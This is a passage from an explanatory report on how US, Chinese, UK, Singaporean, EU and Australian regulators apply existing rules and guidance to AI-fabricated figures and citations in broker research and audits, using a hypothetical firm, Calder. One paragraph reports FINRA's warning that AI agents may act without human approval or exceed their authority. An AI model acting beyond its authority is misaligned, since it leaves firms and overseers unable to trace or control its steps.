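As of December 2026, none of the bodies described here appears to have publicly sanctioned anyone over an AI-fabricated figure or citation. The SEC's cases about AI concern firms' misleading statements about their own use of it. In March 2024, it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for such statements.

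### US brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. It can fine, suspend or expel its members. It also publishes an annual report on what its examiners have seen, which it describes as a "resource or library of information for firms". The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and appears to be the latest. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the FINRA report's section on generative AI is much longer than the previous year's and covers AI agents for the first time.

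FINRA's *GenAI* section lists precautions that firms "may want to consider", including testing a tool's accuracy and reliability, and monitoring its prompts and output once staff are using it. Monitoring may involve storing logs, recording which version of the model was in use and when, and having people check the output for errors. FINRA names hallucinations as a risk. It also found that its members mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A model doing this work can take a figure from the wrong column.

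The binding duties come from FINRA's ordinary rules, which apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 2210 bans false and misleading statements in a broker's communications. FINRA confirmed in May 2024 guidance that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or AI produced them. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business.

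If Calder publishes Norwick's revenue as $512.7 million, the statement is false, and FINRA can apply Rule 2210 without mentioning AI. Under Rule 3110, FINRA would consider whether Calder's procedures gave anyone a fair chance of catching the error. A reasonable system can still miss an error, so a single wrong figure doesn't prove a breach of that rule. Following FINRA's suggested precautions would give Calder much of the evidence it needs to defend itself.

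| Precaution | What Calder could learn from it after the error |
|---|---|
| Testing the tool before use | How often it misreported revenue in filings that staff had already checked |
| Storing prompts and output | Whether the model produced $512.7 million or the analyst mistyped it |
| Recording the model version | Which other reports the same version helped to write |
| Human checks of the output | Who should have opened the 10-K, and whether they did |

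Calder breaks no rule merely by ignoring these suggestions. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes that FINRA's report creates no new rules, but that examiners will look at how firms manage AI in practice. A firm that had taken none of the precautions would find it harder to call its system reasonable, since FINRA had warned it in writing about hallucinations.

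The sentence in FINRA's guidance that connects Rule 3110 with a model's accuracy concerns firms that use AI as part of their supervision, such as a detector that screens reports before publication. It doesn't mention models that draft the reports, although the rule covers that work too. FINRA also notes that generative AI can raise record-keeping questions, but it doesn't say whether firms must keep prompts. The law firm Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) concludes that FINRA recognises that "GenAI is here to stay", so more detailed guidance may follow.

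FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that people may struggle to trace a long chain of steps. For figures, the difficulty of tracing steps matters most. In the tests on Caesars Entertainment, an agent started from a different number in each of three runs, and a reviewer who saw only the final answer could not have known this. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and where to place human checks, but it leaves those decisions to them.

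### Audit evidence in the United States

Auditors of US listed companies and of brokers must follow PCAOB standards. The board can fine a firm that breaks them or revoke its registration.

The PCAOB's staff paper on generative AI, *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), is not binding. Its opening note describes it as "not a rule, policy, or statement of the Board". Most of the audit firms the staff interviewed did not see existing standards as an obstacle to using generative AI. Some nevertheless banned it from audit procedures because of privacy concerns and unreliable output. Others expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work.

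The binding changes are in two standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risks. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) presents them as amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first see their effect in the audit of their 2026 accounts. The amendments don't specifically cover AI or how firms govern it, according to an article from CalCPA, California's accountants' society.

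An auditor following AS 1105 could still catch a model's error. Paragraph .10A of the standard covers electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it. The auditor must then either test the information to see whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it.

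Suppose Norwick receives 3,000 purchase orders from customers and uses a model to copy the amounts into a spreadsheet for its auditor. The model records a $48,000 order as $480,000. Adding up the spreadsheet again wouldn't reveal the mistake. Under paragraph .10A, the auditor would probably have to compare entries with the original orders or test how Norwick checks the model's work. A sample might still miss the error. According to CAQ (2025), which represents US audit firms, a policy statement the PCAOB issued in September 2025 calls the paragraph principles-based and scalable. The amount of testing therefore depends on the circumstances.

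The change to AS 2301 concerns software that picks out items for the auditor to investigate. If a program compares 90,000 Norwick invoices with delivery and payment records and cannot match 600 of them, the auditor must determine whether those 600 indicate misstatements or weak controls before dismissing them as software noise.

A fiscal year that began on 15 December 2025 is only now ending, so unless some firms adopted the amendments early, inspectors have had no completed full-year audits to judge by them. This is one reason nobody has faced a sanction under the amendments.

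### Quality control and the PCAOB's research

QC 1000 covers the audit firm as a whole, including its technology. It requires the firm to identify risks to the quality of its audits, respond to them, and evaluate every year whether its quality control system works. An AI tool that misreads contracts would presumably count as a risk the firm has to manage, though QC 1000 does not set an acceptable error rate.

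The PCAOB adopted the standard in May 2024 and planned for it to take effect in December 2025, but then postponed it for a year to give firms more time (PCAOB, 2025). In September 2026 the board amended it to reduce compliance costs without, in its view, weakening investor protection (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, so no firm can have breached it yet.

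Ho reports in *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* that the board removed two disputed provisions. One would have required some registered firms to design a quality-control system even though they had no audits to apply it to. The other would have required the largest firms to have an outsider assess their quality control. An outside assessor might have asked whether a firm had measured the effect of its AI tools, although neither provision was about AI.

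The PCAOB is also researching how companies and auditors use new technology and how this affects audit quality. Such research can lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* shows that the staff now plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies in financial reporting and by auditors. The page doesn't define the term, but it presumably means AI in general, since it refers to technology that companies already use.

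The PCAOB created a "super intelligence" unit in its enforcement division in November 2026, one of five new units, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026). That may lead to cases. The lack of sanctions until now has been weak evidence that auditors use AI well, because the PCAOB has recently punished few firms for anything. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed actions over audits in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five afterwards. The first 28 accounted for more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties.

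### Are inspectors making the rules?

PCAOB inspectors select audits, read the files and report deficiencies, some of them publicly. Even without a fine, a deficiency can damage a firm's reputation and make it change its methods. Some firms and software suppliers complain that inspectors fill gaps in the standards with their own judgment, so firms have to follow rules they could not have read in advance.

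MindBridge, which sells AI software to auditors, gives the clearest account of this complaint in its 2026 letter to the PCAOB. AS 2301 requires auditors to investigate the items their software identifies. But software like MindBridge's gives every transaction a risk score, so the auditor has to choose the score above which an item needs investigation. The example below uses invented numbers for 40,000 of Norwick's journal entries and assumes that each entry investigated takes 15 minutes.

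| Investigate entries that score above | Entries | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 300 |

No standard specifies the right cut-off. An auditor who chooses 0.95 and finds nothing wrong may satisfy one inspector, while another asks about the 160 entries between 0.90 and 0.95. MindBridge wants the PCAOB to confirm that auditors should set the cut-off before they see the results, link it to the risks they have identified and record their reasons. The proposal is sensible because an auditor who sees the results first could choose whichever cut-off creates the least work.

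It is also unclear what a clean result shows about the entries below the cut-off. According to MindBridge, the PCAOB considered a similar question when it adopted the amendments and decided it could not specify when such a result would be sufficient evidence, because circumstances vary. MindBridge argues that firms therefore repeat the work by hand in case an inspector rejects the software's results.

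*AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, a speech by a PCAOB board member at a MindBridge conference, gives a hypothetical example of how using AI in an audit could go wrong. A firm uses AI to test all of a client's journal entries, inspectors make it "turn over every rock" to explain the model, and the firm goes back to testing a sample. The board member was expressing a personal view. *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), another PCAOB speech, calls for inspectors to have training and clear criteria for judging AI-driven procedures.

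There is little public evidence for the complaint that inspections are inconsistent. MindBridge, which would sell more software if auditors felt safer using it, writes that firms doing similar work get different inspection results, but it gives no examples. EY (2026) also reports inconsistency, but in inspections generally, and attributes it to differing judgments about how much evidence is enough. Another firm, RSM, urged inspectors to look at auditors' judgment and not just at "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Inspection files are confidential, so outsiders can't compare similar cases.

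CalCPA describes actual inspection findings but doesn't identify the reports. Firms had used AI to look for unusual journal entries without recording how they had calibrated the software, what data it used or how they had dealt with false alarms. Inspectors could already object to that under PCAOB standards, which require files that an experienced auditor from outside the engagement can understand. The standards don't specify how much detail about a model is enough, so the complaint seems fair on that point.

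PCAOB staff describe a consultation service that opened in June 2026 in the newsletter of the AAA Auditing Section (2026), an association of accounting academics. Firms can ask the staff how a standard applies and get an informal answer. The staff don't plan to publish the requests, though they may issue guidance on common questions, so one firm may learn something that its competitors don't. The board has also created a council to help modernise inspections. Under its draft plan for 2026–2030, inspections would focus more on firms' quality control but still cover individual audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*.

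The complaint matters much less for fabricated evidence than for risk scores. An inspector doesn't need guidance on AI to fault an audit file that relies on a nonexistent contract clause. Whether the PCAOB should also punish the firm is a separate question. EY wants enforcement to concentrate on intentional or reckless breaches of clear standards that cause identifiable harm. That policy would spare most auditors who carelessly trusted a model.

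### Private-company auditors and investment analysts

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the US standards for audits of private companies, has no separate auditing standard for AI. According to CalCPA's summary of how the existing standards apply, neither an AI-generated list of exceptions nor a dashboard that shows no problems is sufficient evidence on its own. Auditors have to evaluate the output and investigate anomalies themselves. They also need to know whether a tool follows fixed calculations or predicts likely answers, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A note in the file that "AI tool was used" doesn't meet the documentation standard.

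Many investment analysts also belong to the CFA Institute. Its code requires members to have a reasonable and adequate basis, supported by appropriate research, for an investment recommendation. A buy recommendation that depended on revenue growth of 28% when the true rate was 20% could breach that duty, whether a person or an AI tool supplied the number. The institute can suspend a member or withdraw the CFA qualification, but it cannot stop a non-member from working as an analyst.

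### China

The Securities Association of China has addressed false AI output in research more directly than FINRA. In its October 2026 annual report, the association criticised analysts for using false AI content and told brokers to bar analysts from using unverified data, views or conclusions from AI. Brokers generally had no such rules before.

Chinese law requires securities firms to join the association, which can discipline members that break its rules. The annual report shows brokers what the association expects, and they have good reason to comply, but it isn't a rule, so a disciplinary case would probably rely on an older duty. The association's practice standards for research already forbid analysts to base definite conclusions on market rumours they cannot verify. No public penalty appears to have followed the report.

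Brokers still have to decide what counts as verification. An analyst could honestly claim to have verified the quotation in the Founder Securities note, because only its date was wrong. A useful internal rule would therefore require analysts to check each quotation's date, speaker and context in the original source, and would not count a second chatbot as a source.

### The UK, Singapore, the EU and Australia

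The FRC's 2026 guidance for UK auditors covers generative AI and agents, and lists five kinds of deficiency in model output. It isn't an auditing standard, but auditors who use AI must still follow the existing standards, and the FRC can fine firms that breach them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper in December 2024 on how banks manage the risks of AI models, including generative ones. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines under which it would expect all financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and test and monitor it. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can affect how the authority rates an institution's risk.

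Since 2016, EU rules on investment recommendations have required brokers to separate facts from opinions and estimates in their research, and to use reliable sources or clearly flag any doubt about them. A made-up source would break these rules. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority issued a statement on AI in retail investment services, reminding firms that their existing duties to clients still apply. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge, but it creates no new duties. National regulators do most of the enforcement.

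The Australian Securities and Investments Commission examined 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed financial firms and published the results in October 2024. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even fewer had policies on telling consumers about AI use. The review focused on governance and gives little guidance on checking figures. It has no legal force of its own, but the law requires licensed firms to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", a duty that could cover careless advice from a model.

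### General duties or rules for AI

Most of these bodies apply existing duties to AI and add guidance, but the Securities Association of China's instruction is closer to a rule about AI itself. The two approaches would treat the events at Calder differently.

| What happens at Calder | Ban on false statements | Ban on using unverified AI output |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst mistypes revenue as $840 million without using AI | Covered | Not covered |
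| A model supplies $512.7 million and nobody checks | Covered | Covered |
| A model supplies the correct $480 million and nobody checks | Not covered | Covered |
| The figure is false and nobody can tell where it came from | Covered | Hard to prove |

The last row gives the best argument for general duties. Nobody has established whether AI put the wrong date in the Founder note, so a regulator that relied only on a rule about AI might be unable to act. The source of a false figure also matters little to the investor who reads it, and a general duty avoids disputes about what counts as AI.

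The third row is the best argument for a specific rule. Calder got lucky, and its next report may be wrong. A general supervision rule such as Rule 3110 can also cover this case, but only if the regulator shows that the whole supervisory system was unreasonable. A specific rule sets out what the analyst must do before publication, and the regulator can enforce it before anyone reads a false number.

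Specific rules can go out of date before they take effect. The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, the model behind the tool that Deloitte used for its Australian report. The standard takes effect 31 months later, after several generations of newer models have come out. If the board had written GPT-4o's weaknesses into the standard, firms would now be checking for some problems that matter less and missing others, such as those with AI agents.

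The Big Four made a similar argument when the PCAOB asked for comments on its agenda in 2026. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes their letters. EY warned that premature or overly prescriptive standards could hinder innovation. KPMG wrote that AI affects too many parts of an audit for a single rule to cover. PwC wanted guidance soon and possibly changes to the standards later. Deloitte also proposed two phases and acknowledged that moving too slowly would leave auditors without the guidance they need. The firms have an interest in receiving guidance rather than new standards, since the PCAOB can discipline them for breaching a standard but not for departing from staff guidance.

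If inspectors treat an example in staff guidance as the minimum, it works like a rule, even though the board never voted on it and the SEC never approved it. A firm that departs from the example for good reasons would then have to persuade an individual inspector, which is the problem firms already complain about.

A short rule on records would avoid much of this. Regulators could keep the existing duty to publish accurate figures and also require firms to record where AI supplied a figure or citation and who checked it against the original source. The rule wouldn't depend on how a particular model works, so it would go out of date slowly. It would also give investigators the evidence they lacked in the Founder case. The cost would fall most heavily on small firms. Staff could also fill in the record without opening the source, so inspectors would still need to check some entries.
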